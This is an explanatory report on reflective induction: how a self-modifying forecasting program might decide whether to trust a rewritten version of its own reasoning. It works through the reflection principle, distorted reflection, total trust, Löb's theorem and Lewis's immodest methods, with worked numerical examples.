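# Reflective induction and confidence in one's own reasoning when that reasoning changes

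## What the problem is and which ideas it needs

Reflective induction means using one's inductive reasoning to assess and revise that reasoning process itself. Consider a program that forecasts public events. Each day it answers questions such as "Will Brent crude trade above $90 on 1 March?" with probabilities. Its current forecasting routine, A, searches the news, makes five separate estimates and averages them. The program is also allowed to rewrite itself, and it has drafted a new routine, B, which gives more weight to estimates backed by better evidence. Whether it should switch depends on whether B will forecast better than A over the next 500 questions, but A is its only means of judging claims about the future. If A tends to be overconfident, its estimate of how well B will do may well be overconfident too.

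Research systems already do parts of this. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a routine much like A, with adaptive search, several independent runs, a supervising agent that reconciles them and a final statistical correction. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a forecasting agent whose parameters and skill library change as real events settle its questions. *ForecastCompass* (2026) adds a memory of principles for updating probabilities, which the agent revises using past results. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) is the closest match to the choice between A and B, because its self-modifying agent forecasts the outcome of a code change before making it. The forecasting rules also change during the run, and the forecasts' average error fell from one version to the next.

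Such programs are also competent forecasters. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935).

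### Basic terms

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Credences are calibrated when they match how often the claims turn out to be true. Suppose the program has given a credence of 0.8 to 100 claims. If about 80 of them came true, it is calibrated at that level, and if only 65 did, it is overconfident. Calibration applies only to a set of claims, and a program can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if 40% of all questions resolve "yes", a program that answers 0.4 to every question is perfectly calibrated.

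A belief-forming process is the procedure, in a person or a program, that turns evidence and computation into credences. A and B are two such processes. Different processes can draw very different credences from the same evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) gives an example in which someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. A reasoner who assumes that the urn-maker chose the chance of red at random, with every value equally likely, gives the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. A reasoner who assumes that the urn began with ten red and ten white balls gives 7/11, because seven of the eleven balls left are red. Both calculate correctly, but they get different answers because they started with different assumptions about the urn.

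Self-modification is a change that a reasoner makes to its own belief-forming process. The successor is the reasoner that exists after the change, whether it is a rewritten version of the old one or a newly built one. If the program adopts B, the program running B is its successor.

A reasoner usually cannot work out in advance everything its successor will conclude. Fallenstein and Soares explain in *Vingean Reflection* that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The reasoner therefore has to approve its successor's design on more abstract grounds. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make against Kasparov, but they understood how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would play effectively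 to win.

The forecasting program has one advantage here, because it can run B on old questions. The Hindustan Times article reports that developers already do this with their bots, supplying a snapshot of past data to see how a change in instructions would have altered the forecast. B's answers to next year's questions remain unknown, though, and *AIA Forecaster* observes that testing on future events is slow because the tester has to wait for them to happen.

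### Three kinds of change

A reasoner's credences can change in three quite different ways.

- **New evidence.** A government publishes its unemployment figures, and the program raises its credence in an interest-rate cut from 0.55 to 0.7. Routine A is the same as before and has run for the same time.
- **More computation with the same algorithm.** With no fresh news, the program makes fifty estimates where it used to make five, and the average moves.
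- **A new algorithm.** The program replaces A with B. Its credences may now differ on every question, although it has learned nothing new about any of them.

Standard theories of rational belief deal mainly with new evidence. They assume a reasoner has already drawn every consequence of what it knows, so only new information from outside can change its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given move would do in a given game. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and cannot hold a full model of it, and she is made of parts that she can alter. She has to cope with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what she already knows, and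 which more computation can reduce. When she tries to improve herself, she also needs some assurance that the changes help.

Whether a reasoner has taken in new evidence or changed its algorithm depends on what counts as part of the reasoner. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, resolved questions change the forecasting agent's parameters. This is a fixed algorithm taking in evidence if the reasoner includes the training procedure, but a change of algorithm if the reasoner is only the agent. Both descriptions are legitimate, but a theorem that holds under one may fail under the other.

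Each formal result covers only some of these changes. A theorem about how credences should respond to evidence does not justify changing the rule for responding, and a guarantee about longer computation assumes that the algorithm stays the same. So this report states which changes each result below covers.

### Too little confidence and too much

If the program has no confidence that A's credences track the facts, it has no reason to let A run longer, since fifty estimates from an uninformative source tell it no more than five. It also has no reason to improve itself, because a favourable judgement of B is just another output of A. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano goes further and asks why an agent without some notion of trust in its own reasoning should even believe that its continued existence is valuable.

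The problem can't be solved by a blanket principle such as "Whatever I believe is true" or, for a reasoner with credences, "My credences are always well placed." Both principles fail for sentences about the reasoner's own beliefs. Christiano's example is the sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability." Suppose the program can read its own credences exactly. If its credence in X is below 50%, X is true, and the program should be nearly certain of it. If its credence is 50% or higher, X is false, and the credence should be close to 0. Therefore no credence in X is well placed.

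This doesn't trouble Christiano much. If he learned that he gave X a probability of 49%, he writes, he would change his mind and start believing X, just as he would on learning any other relevant fact. That works well if X refers to the credence he had a moment ago, but if it refers to his current credence, changing his mind makes X false and he has to change it again.

To decide whether to switch to B, the program must be able to ask whether its forecasts will be better after the switch. Forbidding it to hold beliefs about its own beliefs would rule out that question, though it would not affect its forecasts about oil prices or elections. The program needs enough confidence in itself to act on its own reasoning, but in a form weak enough that sentences like X don't undermine it.

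### What a theory can prove about itself

Logicians met a stricter version of this difficulty long before anyone tried to build self-modifying programs. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, both precise enough for a computer to check. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true.

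By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal theory F with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sets out the proof. In outline, Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers, so that F, a theory about numbers, can also express facts about what F proves. He then constructed a sentence G such that F proves "G holds if and only if F has no proof of G".

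Suppose F proves G. Checking a proof is mechanical arithmetic, so F also proves that it has a proof of G, and from the equivalence it then proves the negation of G. That makes F inconsistent, so if F is consistent, it does not prove G. This argument can be carried out within F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, so a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

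For the same reason, F cannot prove its own soundness. If F could prove "whatever F proves is true", it could also prove that it never proves the false sentence 0 = 1, and this would be a proof of its own consistency.

Now suppose the forecasting program rewrites itself only when it has a proof in F that the rewrite is an improvement, and that B would follow the same policy for later rewrites. One argument for approving B once and for all is that every rewrite B makes will come with such a proof, and that whatever F proves is true. But F cannot prove that everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, F cannot even prove of a single sentence that the sentence is true if F proves it, unless F already proves that sentence.

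Popular accounts often miss the theorem's limits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, it concerns proof within F, and for many theories people can establish consistency by other convincing means. The theorem doesn't apply to some weak theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. It also allows a program to be 99.9% confident that F is consistent because mathematicians have used F for a century without finding a contradiction.

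Even a consistent reasoner can be wrong about itself. Suppose we add to the standard axioms of arithmetic a new axiom that those axioms are inconsistent. If the standard axioms are consistent, the new axiom is false, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the enlarged theory is still consistent. Because it includes the standard axioms, the enlarged theory also proves, falsely, that it is itself inconsistent.

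### Where the question comes from

Philosophers have long asked what justifies induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Justifying it by its past success is circular, because that argument is itself inductive. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addressed this problem in two essays in July 2008. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he accepts the circularity. A reasoner can examine any of its principles, including induction, but only with the mind it currently has.

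The second essay, *My Kind of Reflection* (2008), explains where this view came from. When Yudkowsky writes about using induction to license induction, he has in mind "an inductive AI considering a rewrite of the part of itself that performs induction", which turns a philosophical puzzle into a design problem. If nobody would want the AI to delete its capacity for induction, he argues, then a philosophy on which induction is unjustifiable is mistaken somewhere. He expects a well-built AI to treat the transistors inside it like any others in its environment, and to judge a rewrite by its expected results.

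Yudkowsky does not make agreement with oneself a goal, because five accurate maps of a city will agree, but so will an imaginary map and four copies of it. (Whether a process's endorsement of itself is evidence for it is a question about measuring reliability.) He says he had not yet formalised the difference between a legitimate reflective loop and circular reasoning.

The formal work came later. Yudkowsky's talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit was largely about a problem that *AI reflection problem* describes as building an AI that can prove things about its own proofs and modify itself based on those proofs, without losing its ability to modify itself further. MIRI made the problem part of its research programme.

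Christiano doubts that the problem deserves such special treatment. If an agent is as good as people are at estimating quantities, he argues, then the value of a future that contains its successor is one more quantity to estimate, and the agent will not predictably overestimate or underestimate it. People have no axiom of self-trust either; they trust themselves as far as their record warrants. His conclusion follows if the agent can estimate this quantity well, but that skill is what is in doubt. The forecasting program may have a record of thousands of resolved questions about prices and elections but almost none about rewrites of itself. The falling errors in *Predict Before You Modify* suggest that a program can learn to make such forecasts, at least for code changes whose effects it can observe soon.

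### The order of the tasks

The program first needs a standard of self-trust, which is a rule for when its present credences should defer to its later ones. It then has to measure how reliable A is, because its assessment of B can be no more reliable than A, the routine that produces it. It can assess B only after these two steps, using proof, probability or tests.

Research began with agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall in *Understanding Trust* that Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for these agents, and that Stuart Armstrong then pointed out that agents who reason with probabilities do not face it. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their design, so the probabilistic approach needs results of its own. Where neither proof nor probability settles whether to adopt B, the program can use an acceptance test, which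 admits a change only if measured evidence passes a set threshold. If the program adopts B, A's track record no longer describes the routine in use, and the program has to decide how much confidence to place in B's forecasts while B has hardly any record of its own.

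## Deciding when to defer to one's future beliefs

Suppose the forecasting program learns that its credence in a claim will be 0.9 a week from now, but not why. If it will get there by reading a week of accurate news and weighing it properly, it should move to 0.9 today, because next week's program will have all of today's evidence and more. If a bug will raise its credence to 0.9, it has no reason to change its credence today. A standard of self-trust has to handle both cases, as well as the common one where the program can't tell which it is in.

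### The reflection principle and the bets behind it

Bas van Fraassen proposed the best-known standard in *Belief and the Will* (1984). Let Cr₀ stand for a reasoner's present credences and Cr₁ for its credences at some later time. The reflection principle is that, for any claim H and any number r,

Cr₀(H | Cr₁(H) = r) = r

The upright bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the present credence in H on the supposition that the later credence will be r. The present credence therefore equals the average of the possible later credences, weighted by how likely each one is. If the program thinks its credence is equally likely to end at 0.9 or 0.1, its credence now should be 0.5. The program can never expect its credence to rise, because it should then have raised it already.

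Van Fraassen's argument used a Dutch book, a set of bets that a reasoner regards as fair one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Briggs (2009) sets out the bets in general form in *Distorted Reflection*. For a numerical example, suppose that a program with credence 0.7 in a claim will buy or sell, for $70, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and likewise for other credences. The program thinks there is an even chance that its credence in H will be 0.9 tomorrow. Its credence in H today, given that tomorrow's will be 0.9, is only 0.7, but the reflection principle requires 0.9. A bookmaker who knows this offers the program three bets.

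- **Bet 1, today.** The program sells the bookmaker a ticket on H for $70, on the understanding that it will refund the $70 and cancel the ticket unless tomorrow's credence is 0.9. The price is fair, since on that condition the program's credence in H is 0.7.
- **Bet 2, today.** The program wins $10 if tomorrow's credence is 0.9 and loses $10 if it isn't. This is fair at even chances.
- **Bet 3, tomorrow, and only if the credence is then 0.9.** The program buys a ticket on H from the bookmaker for $90, which is now its fair price.

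| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence becomes 0.9, H true | −$30 | +$10 | +$10 | −$10 |
| Credence becomes 0.9, H false | +$70 | +$10 | −$90 | −$10 |
| Credence becomes something else | $0 | −$10 | no bet | −$10 |

The program loses $20 by selling at $70 and buying back at $90, and bet 2 spreads that loss over the cases in which the credence never reaches 0.9. In general, let n be the present credence in H given a later credence of r, and d the present credence that r will be the later credence. With $100 tickets, the sure loss is $100 × d × (r − n). If n is larger than r, the bookmaker still wins by taking the other side of every bet, so only a program with n = r is safe from a sure loss. The argument requires d to be above zero and both credences to be well defined.

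Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that a reasoner who sees the third bet coming will refuse the first two. Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms answered them convincingly. Van Fraassen (1995) defended a more general version of the principle and no longer relied on the bets.

### Later selves that nobody should defer to

In 1991 two philosophers published examples in which following the reflection principle would be absurd. In David Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it this afternoon, you are certain that your later credence in "I can fly" will be 0.99. The principle then requires your credence to be 0.99 now.

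William Talbott's counterexample to the reflection principle involves only ordinary forgetting. Suppose you are eating spaghetti for dinner. You know that you will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti about one evening in ten, so your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. The reflection principle therefore implies that you should now be 90% confident that you are eating something else, even though you can see the spaghetti in front of you.

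Reflection fails in the drug case because the drug changes how evidence turns into credence, as a faulty edit to routine A would. It fails in the dinner case because evidence has been lost, even though the reasoning is still sound, as would happen if the program deleted its logs to save space. So keeping a program's algorithm unchanged isn't enough to make reflection safe. Spohn (2023) accordingly limits the principle to better-informed later selves and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse. A sensible precaution in the same spirit would be for the forecasting program to store its old credences where its successor can consult them.

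The bookmaker still makes money in these examples. Before taking LSQ, you would charge a few cents for a ticket that pays out if you can fly, and afterwards you would buy it back for $99. So the fact that a reasoner will certainly lose money does not show that their present credences are defective.

Christensen's diagnosis is that beliefs held at different times don't have to agree, any more than two people's beliefs do. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* goes further, arguing that, for judging rationality, your relation to your later self is not importantly different from your relation to someone else. This view would let us reject the reflection principle, but it also conflicts with conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, under which a reasoner who learns E and nothing more should move its credence in H to its earlier credence in H given E. Briggs thinks this gives up too much,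 because inference and planning need a person's earlier and later selves to fit together better than two strangers would. A Dutch book like the one above also supports conditionalisation.

Briggs instead separates incoherence from self-doubt. Believing both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because there is no possible world where both are true. Believing that one holds two contradictory beliefs is only self-doubt, and it may be correct, since people do hold contradictory beliefs.

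Briggs identifies which defect a Dutch book exposes by keeping the bets fixed and asking whether they could win in some possible world, including worlds where the reasoner's credences are different. Suppose the program makes bets 1 and 2 and its credence then stays at 0.6, so there is no third bet and it loses $10. Had the credence gone to 0.9 and H been false, those two bets would have paid $80. The program never collects the $80, because whenever its credence reaches 0.9 it also makes the third bet. The bets can win, and the program loses only because its own credence both settles the bets and determines which ones it accepts, so this Dutch book exposes self-doubt. The bets against a reasoner who breaks conditionalisation depend on the evidence and not on its credences. If the reasoner can't mistake its evidence, those bets lose in every world compatible with what it learns, so they expose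 incoherence.

This seems right about the drug case. Your present credence that you can fly is fine, and the way to avoid the sure loss is to stop your drugged self from trading. But philosophers have continued to debate how much the bets prove. In *Reflection and conditionalization*, Van Fraassen (2023) replies to Michael Rescorla, who re-examined the arguments as they apply to reasoners who don't fully know their own credences.

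### Two repairs and a worked case

Briggs's first repair, qualified reflection, keeps the formula and adds two conditions. The reasoner must be certain that it will update by conditionalisation, and certain that whatever it takes as evidence will be true. The formula then follows from the probability axioms, given some idealising assumptions, including that the reasoner knows its own present credences and that its possible bodies of evidence exclude one another. The proof considers every body of evidence that would lead to a later credence of r in H. The reasoner's present credence in H conditional on each of these is r, because it will update by conditionalisation, and whichever one it receives will be true. Its present credence in H, given a later credence of r, is therefore an average of numbers that all equal r, which is r.

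The conditions exclude LSQ and the forgotten dinner, but the principle still applies to other cases. In an example that Briggs adapts from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. If she expects to receive sound evidence and weigh it properly, she should lower her confidence today. The same applies to a program whose early forecasts usually fall as more news arrives.

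Few reasoners can be certain of either condition, and under the slightest doubt qualified reflection gives no advice. Briggs's second repair, distorted reflection, covers the uncertain cases:

Cr₀(H | Cr₁(H) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which the reasoner expects r to be too high. For each way the later credence could come to be r, the reasoner subtracts from r their present credence in H given that things went that way. D is the average of these differences, with each weighted by the probability that things went that way given that the later credence is r.

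Suppose there is a 10% chance that a bug corrupts the program's forecasting process before next week. An intact process is calibrated, and ends at a credence of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. A corrupt process always ends at 0.9, and H is true in half of those cases. In 1,000 such situations, the program should expect the following results.

| Process and later credence | Cases | Cases in which H is true |
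|---|---|---|
| Intact, ends at 0.9 | 450 | 405 |
| Intact, ends at 0.1 | 450 | 45 |
| Corrupt, ends at 0.9 | 100 | 50 |

The later credence is 0.9 in 550 cases, and H is true in 455 of them. The present credence in H, given a later credence of 0.9, should therefore be 455/550, or about 0.83. Distorted reflection gives the same answer. Only a corrupt process contributes error, in the amount of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of corruption given a later credence of 0.9 is 100/550. The expected error D is therefore about 0.07, and subtracting it from 0.9 gives 0.83. A later credence of 0.9 raises the chance of corruption from 10% to 18% because the corrupt process always produces a 0.9, while the intact one does so only half the time. A later credence of 0.1 needs no correction, since only an intact process can produce it.

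The program's present credence in H should be 0.5, because H is true in 500 of the 1,000 cases. Its expected later credence is 0.54. The program can foresee that its credence will rise on average, but it shouldn't raise its present credence to match. A bookmaker can also use the gap of 0.04 to extract $4 for every $100 ticket from a program that has estimated all its risks correctly.

If c is the chance of corruption, the corrected credence is (0.9 + 0.1c)/(1 + c), which is 0.89 when c is 1% and 0.63 when c is 50%. A small suspicion of corruption therefore calls for only a small departure from the reflection principle.

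A visible trace of corruption, such as a failed integrity check, would help. The program could use 0.9 after a clean check and should use 0.5 after a failed one. Before the result is known, though, the right figure is still 0.83. Briggs makes this point with a magician, Persi, who is so persuasive that you will believe whatever he says about a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows the result. If he convinces you that the coin landed heads, the chance that it did is 95%, which is 90% for knowledge plus 5% for a lucky guess. Beforehand, that figure is the same whether or not he talks faster when he is guessing.

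A value of D near zero isn't always a sign of good judgement. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a reasoner who expects to misjudge its evidence badly but has no idea in which direction will also satisfy the reflection principle. As Briggs says, distorted reflection follows from the probability axioms and is useful in the way that Bayes's theorem is. Any coherent program satisfies it, including one that puts its risk of corruption at one in a billion without checking. A program can use the formula to work out what a given degree of self-doubt implies, but it has to get that degree from another source, such as its track record.

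### Later selves that are unsure of themselves

The reflection principle has another weakness, which appears even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the program learns its later credences in every claim at once. Call this whole assignment of credences p. The natural extension of the principle is

Cr₀(H | Cr₁ is p) = p(H)

H can be any claim, including "Cr₁ is p". The left-hand side is then the credence that Cr₁ is p, given that Cr₁ is p, which is 1. The right-hand side must also be 1, so p must assign credence 1 to "Cr₁ is p". Under the extended principle, one can therefore defer only to a later self that is completely certain of all its own credences.

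*The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (Elga 2013) gives this proof for a related principle, which says to defer to the credences that would be ideally rational in one's present situation. In one of Elga's examples, ground control warns a pilot that he will almost certainly suffer from a lack of oxygen, which impairs judgement without the sufferer noticing. His air in fact stays normal and he reasons perfectly, but until he learns this he should be unsure whether his credences are the rational ones. It can therefore be perfectly rational to doubt one's own rationality, but the original principle rules this out.

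Elga's solution adapts an idea that Ned Hall had about objective chance. Imagine several advisers, of whom exactly one is the true expert, and suppose that it is Sherlock. You shouldn't simply adopt Sherlock's credences, because Sherlock may not know that he is the expert, and you are supposing that he is. You should adopt the credences he would have after learning it. Applied to later selves, this becomes

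Cr₀(H | Cr₁ is p) = p(H | Cr₁ is p)

The later self first receives the information about itself that it lacked, and only then does the reasoner defer to it.

The unmarked clock in Elga's title illustrates the difference with numbers. Its minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. You glance at it when it reads 12:17 and can't tell 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18 apart, so you reasonably give each about 33%, which makes you 99% confident that the time is one of the three. But if the clock reads 12:16 or 12:18, your credences should have centred on that time, and your confidence in the original three times should have been only 66%. Averaging the credences that might be rational gives about 77%, well below the reasonable 99%. Under the new principle, you first add to each candidate the information that it is the rational one. Since 66% would be rational only if the time were 12:16 or 12:18, that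 information guarantees that the time is among the three, and the average returns to 99%.

The new formula is too weak to serve as a standard of trust by itself. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) object in *Deference Done Better* that it lets a reasoner defer to an anti-expert, a source whose opinions tend to be wrong. For example, suppose a successor with a sign error assigns H a credence of 0.1 whenever H is true and 0.9 whenever H is false. It knows that it has this fault, but it can't read its own outputs. Given that the successor's credence is 0.1, the program should be certain of H, and the successor would be too if it learned that credence. The two sides of the formula therefore agree, even though anyone who bets on the successor's actual credences will lose every time.

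Doubt about one's *present* credences is harder to express than doubt about later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She ought to regard her confidence as too high. But if she is coherent and knows exactly what her credences are, her credence in the diagnosis, conditional on that credence being 0.9, can only be 0.9, so she can express the doubt only by changing the credence itself.

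### Letting the later self decide

Dorst and colleagues define deference by way of decisions. To defer to a source is to prefer making any decision with its opinions instead of one's own. Their condition on credences, total trust, uses expectations. Let X be any quantity, such as the payoff of a bet, and let Exp₀[X] and Exp₁[X] be its expected value according to the present credences and the later ones. A reasoner totally trusts its later self if, for every quantity X and every number t,

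Exp₀[X | Exp₁[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

For a single claim H, let X be 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false. The condition then becomes Cr₀(H | Cr₁(H) ≥ t) ≥ t. For example, if the program learns that its later credence in H will be at least 0.9, its current credence in H should also be at least 0.9. The successor with the sign error fails this condition, because the program should be certain that H is false if it learns that the successor's credence in H will be at least 0.9.

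Dorst and colleagues prove that a reasoner totally trusts a source exactly when, in every decision problem, it expects to do at least as well by letting the source choose as by fixing any option now. To prove one half of this, suppose a program's total trust in its later self fails for some X and t, and the later self can choose between X dollars and t dollars. The later self takes X whenever it expects X to be at least t. In just those cases, the program expects X to be worth less than t on average, so it expects to do better by taking the t dollars now.

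The other half is easy to prove with only two options. Let X be the payoff of the first option minus the payoff of the second. The later self picks the first only if it expects X to be at least zero. Total trust implies that the program, conditional on that choice, also expects X to be at least zero, so delegating is no worse than settling on the second option now. The same argument with the options swapped shows that delegating is no worse than settling on the first. The full theorem covers decisions with more options, where the proof is harder.

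This extends a result about evidence that I. J. Good proved in 1967. If a reasoner can get evidence before a decision without giving anything up, it should never expect to do worse by waiting for the evidence, and it should expect to do better if the evidence might change its choice. In the proof, the reasoner picks the option that looks best after each possible piece of evidence. Given that evidence, this option's expected payoff is at least as high as that of the option it would have picked without looking. Averaging over the possible evidence preserves the inequality. Good's result assumes that the reasoner will conditionalise on true evidence, and that looking does not itself change the payoffs.

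Suppose that, in the worked case, someone offers to sell the program a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. With a present credence of 0.5, the program would decline at either price below. The table gives the expected profit from deciding now and from leaving the decision to next week's program.

| Price of the ticket | Decide now | Leave it to a later self that is certainly intact | Leave it to a later self with a 10% chance of corruption |
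|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | +$15.00 | +$12.50 |
| $85 | $0 | +$2.50 | −$1.25 |

If the process is certain to stay intact, waiting is worthwhile at both $60 and $85, as Good's theorem implies. With a 10% risk of corruption, waiting is still worthwhile at $60, but at $85 the later self buys a ticket worth only about $83 on average. Total trust therefore fails, though the program should still delegate at most prices. A program that knows about the risk can do better than either deciding now or simply delegating by instructing its successor to treat a probability of 0.9 as 0.83.

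Good's theorem applies only to a reasoner that learns something new and handles it correctly. The theorem of Dorst and colleagues applies however the later credences come about, whether through new evidence, longer computation or a complete rewrite of the reasoner, so total trust is the most promising of the standards for a program that may replace its own algorithm.

Total trust is very demanding, however, when applied to every quantity. Suppose the later self always knows its own credence in H. Consider a bet that pays $10 if H is true and loses $90 if it is false, and that is void unless the later credence is 0.9. The later self's expected gain from this bet is $0, whatever its credence turns out to be. Total trust then requires the program to expect a gain of at least $0 from the bet today, so its credence in H, given a later credence of 0.9, must be at least 0.9. The opposite bet shows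 that it must be at most 0.9. Total trust therefore implies the reflection principle for later selves with complete self-knowledge. The two principles differ only when the later self is unsure of its own credences.

A program can relax the condition by applying it only to the decisions it means to hand over. If the payoffs depend only on H, not on the successor's beliefs about H, a successor can be underconfident but not overconfident and still meet the relaxed condition. A successor whose 0.9 forecasts come true 95% of the time and whose 0.1 forecasts come true 5% of the time passes. It will turn down some good bets, but the program would have turned those down today too. A successor whose 0.9 forecasts come true 83% of the time fails, because it will accept bets that the program should refuse.

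### Choosing a standard for a new algorithm

If only the program's evidence will change, and the program is confident that it will handle that evidence properly, qualified reflection is enough. That principle covers only learning from evidence, so it doesn't apply when the program runs the same algorithm for longer. For that case, a theorem about logical inductors gives an approximate inequality, much like total trust, between present and later credences. A logical inductor is a program that revises its credences in mathematical sentences as it computes, in such a way that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money from it at limited risk.

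Replacing routine A with routine B is harder. Briggs describes an agnostic considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects that after a few years her credence in God's existence will be 0.9. If she thinks the university will ruin her standards, she should ignore that number. If she thinks it will teach her to notice evidence she now misses, she should defer to the number. If she suspects it will do some of both, she should correct the number, as in the worked case. Briggs concedes that the account can't cover an education that gives her good reason to question conditionalisation itself. Rewriting a program's learning rule might give the program the same kind of reason.

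Even a less drastic rewrite makes it hard to say how much A should rely on B's forecasts. Suppose both routines have read the same news, and A arrives at 0.6 and B at 0.9. Briggs assumes that, once the evidence is fixed, a later credence typically has no further bearing on the claim. This would be right if A had already drawn every consequence of the news. But A is a limited reasoner, and it can learn from B's figure just as a person who is bad at arithmetic can learn from a calculator. If 85% of B's past 0.9 forecasts on similar questions came true, and A has no reason to think this question unusual, A's credence given B's 0.9 should be close to 0.85, even if A doesn't know how B works.

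The program should therefore use distorted reflection, with D estimated from B's results, when it needs a number. When deciding whether to hand over a class of decisions, it should use total trust, restricted to the quantities those decisions depend on.

Both tests compare B's later opinions with the program's *present* ones, so neither settles whether to switch. If the program keeps A, A will also go on reading the news. Suppose A will end at 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances, B will end at 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chances, and both are calibrated. For decisions that depend only on H, the program can totally trust either of them. But if it is offered a $60 ticket that pays $100 if H is true, it expects to make $15 by leaving the choice to A and only $5 by leaving it to B, because A separates likely events from unlikely ones more sharply. A program that adopted every successor it could trust would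 switch to B and give up $10 in expected profit. Besides checking whether it can trust B, the program has to estimate how well each routine will do on the decisions ahead.

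## Measuring one's own reliability and correcting for it

The forecasting program needs a measure of A's reliability before it relies on A's assessment of B. The easiest way to get one would be to have A estimate its own accuracy. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, Lewis (1971) examined the value of such an estimate.

Lewis used "inductive method" to mean a systematic rule for turning evidence into degrees of belief, so A and B both count. An inductive method can estimate many quantities, including the accuracy of inductive methods. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He compared choosing a method to choosing among consumer magazines that also rank consumer magazines. To use the rankings, a reader would first have to choose a magazine to trust.

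Lewis argued that only an immodest method deserves trust, meaning one that does not estimate any other method to be more accurate than itself. If a method's best estimate is that another is more accurate, then trusting it completely means dropping it. But a method can easily be immodest without being reliable. Lewis borrowed the example of a crystal-gazer who looked into her ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

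For a program that states probabilities, immodesty is close to automatic. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is its squared distance from the outcome, counted as 1 or 0 (the Brier score, where lower is better). A program with credence p in a claim expects a forecast of q to incur a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The expected penalty is smallest when the forecast q equals the credence p. A program with a credence of 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 for its own forecast and 0.17 for a rival's forecast of 0.7. The rival expects 0.21 for its own forecast and 0.22 for the program's. Each expects its own forecast to do better by 0.01, so an onlooker can't tell from these expectations which is right.

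Lewis hoped that immodesty would at least narrow the choice among the λ-methods, a family of rules that Rudolf Carnap studied. A λ-method adds λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible kinds of thing, to the real sample and predicts from the proportions in the enlarged sample. Lewis proved that exactly one λ-method was immodest on any given evidence. But when the sample was empty or uniform, that method was λ = 0, under which a single red ball makes it certain that the next will be red. He concluded that something was wrong with his assumptions. A critic soon pointed out that Lewis had counted accuracy in circumstances that the evidence already excludes. Without those circumstances, every λ-method is immodest on any evidence, so the test eliminates none of them.

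A can be immodest and still recommend B. It can expect B to do better if B will use information or computation that A lacks, just as it expects its own forecasts to improve after tomorrow's news. The calculation above doesn't cover this case because it compares only forecasts that the program already has.

An anti-inductive reasoner, who expects the future to reverse the past, also approves of its own method. After r successes in n trials, an ordinary reasoner might put the chance of another success at (r + 1)/(n + 2). The anti-inductive reasoner puts it at (n − r + 1)/(n + 2). If the ordinary reasoner's method has worked in all nine trials and the anti-inductive reasoner's has failed in all nine, each gives its own method a 10/11 chance of working next time.

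### Checking induction by induction

In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky replies that a reasoner has nothing better than induction itself to check induction with. He adopts the physicist E. T. Jaynes's principle that a calculation should use all the available information, as far as computing power permits. He concludes that anyone who thinks induction works should also use it on questions about induction. He grants that "Because induction works" is a circular answer to the question of *why* induction works. But the probability a program should assign on the next round depends on *whether* induction works, and he holds that the program may use induction to answer that question.

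He also expects such a check to find faults. To an untrained mind, Thor seems a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations. As people learned more about how the universe works, they used their existing standards to revise their standard of simplicity.

A check is informative if it would probably have come out differently had the method been bad. The crystal-gazer's check is uninformative if she would have seen "Yes" in either case. Suppose an audit of A's old forecasts would pass a sound routine 95% of the time and a badly flawed one 10% of the time. Someone who starts out undecided should be about 90% confident in A after it passes. The audit relies on induction, because it assumes A's past accuracy is a guide to its future accuracy, but A could have failed it.

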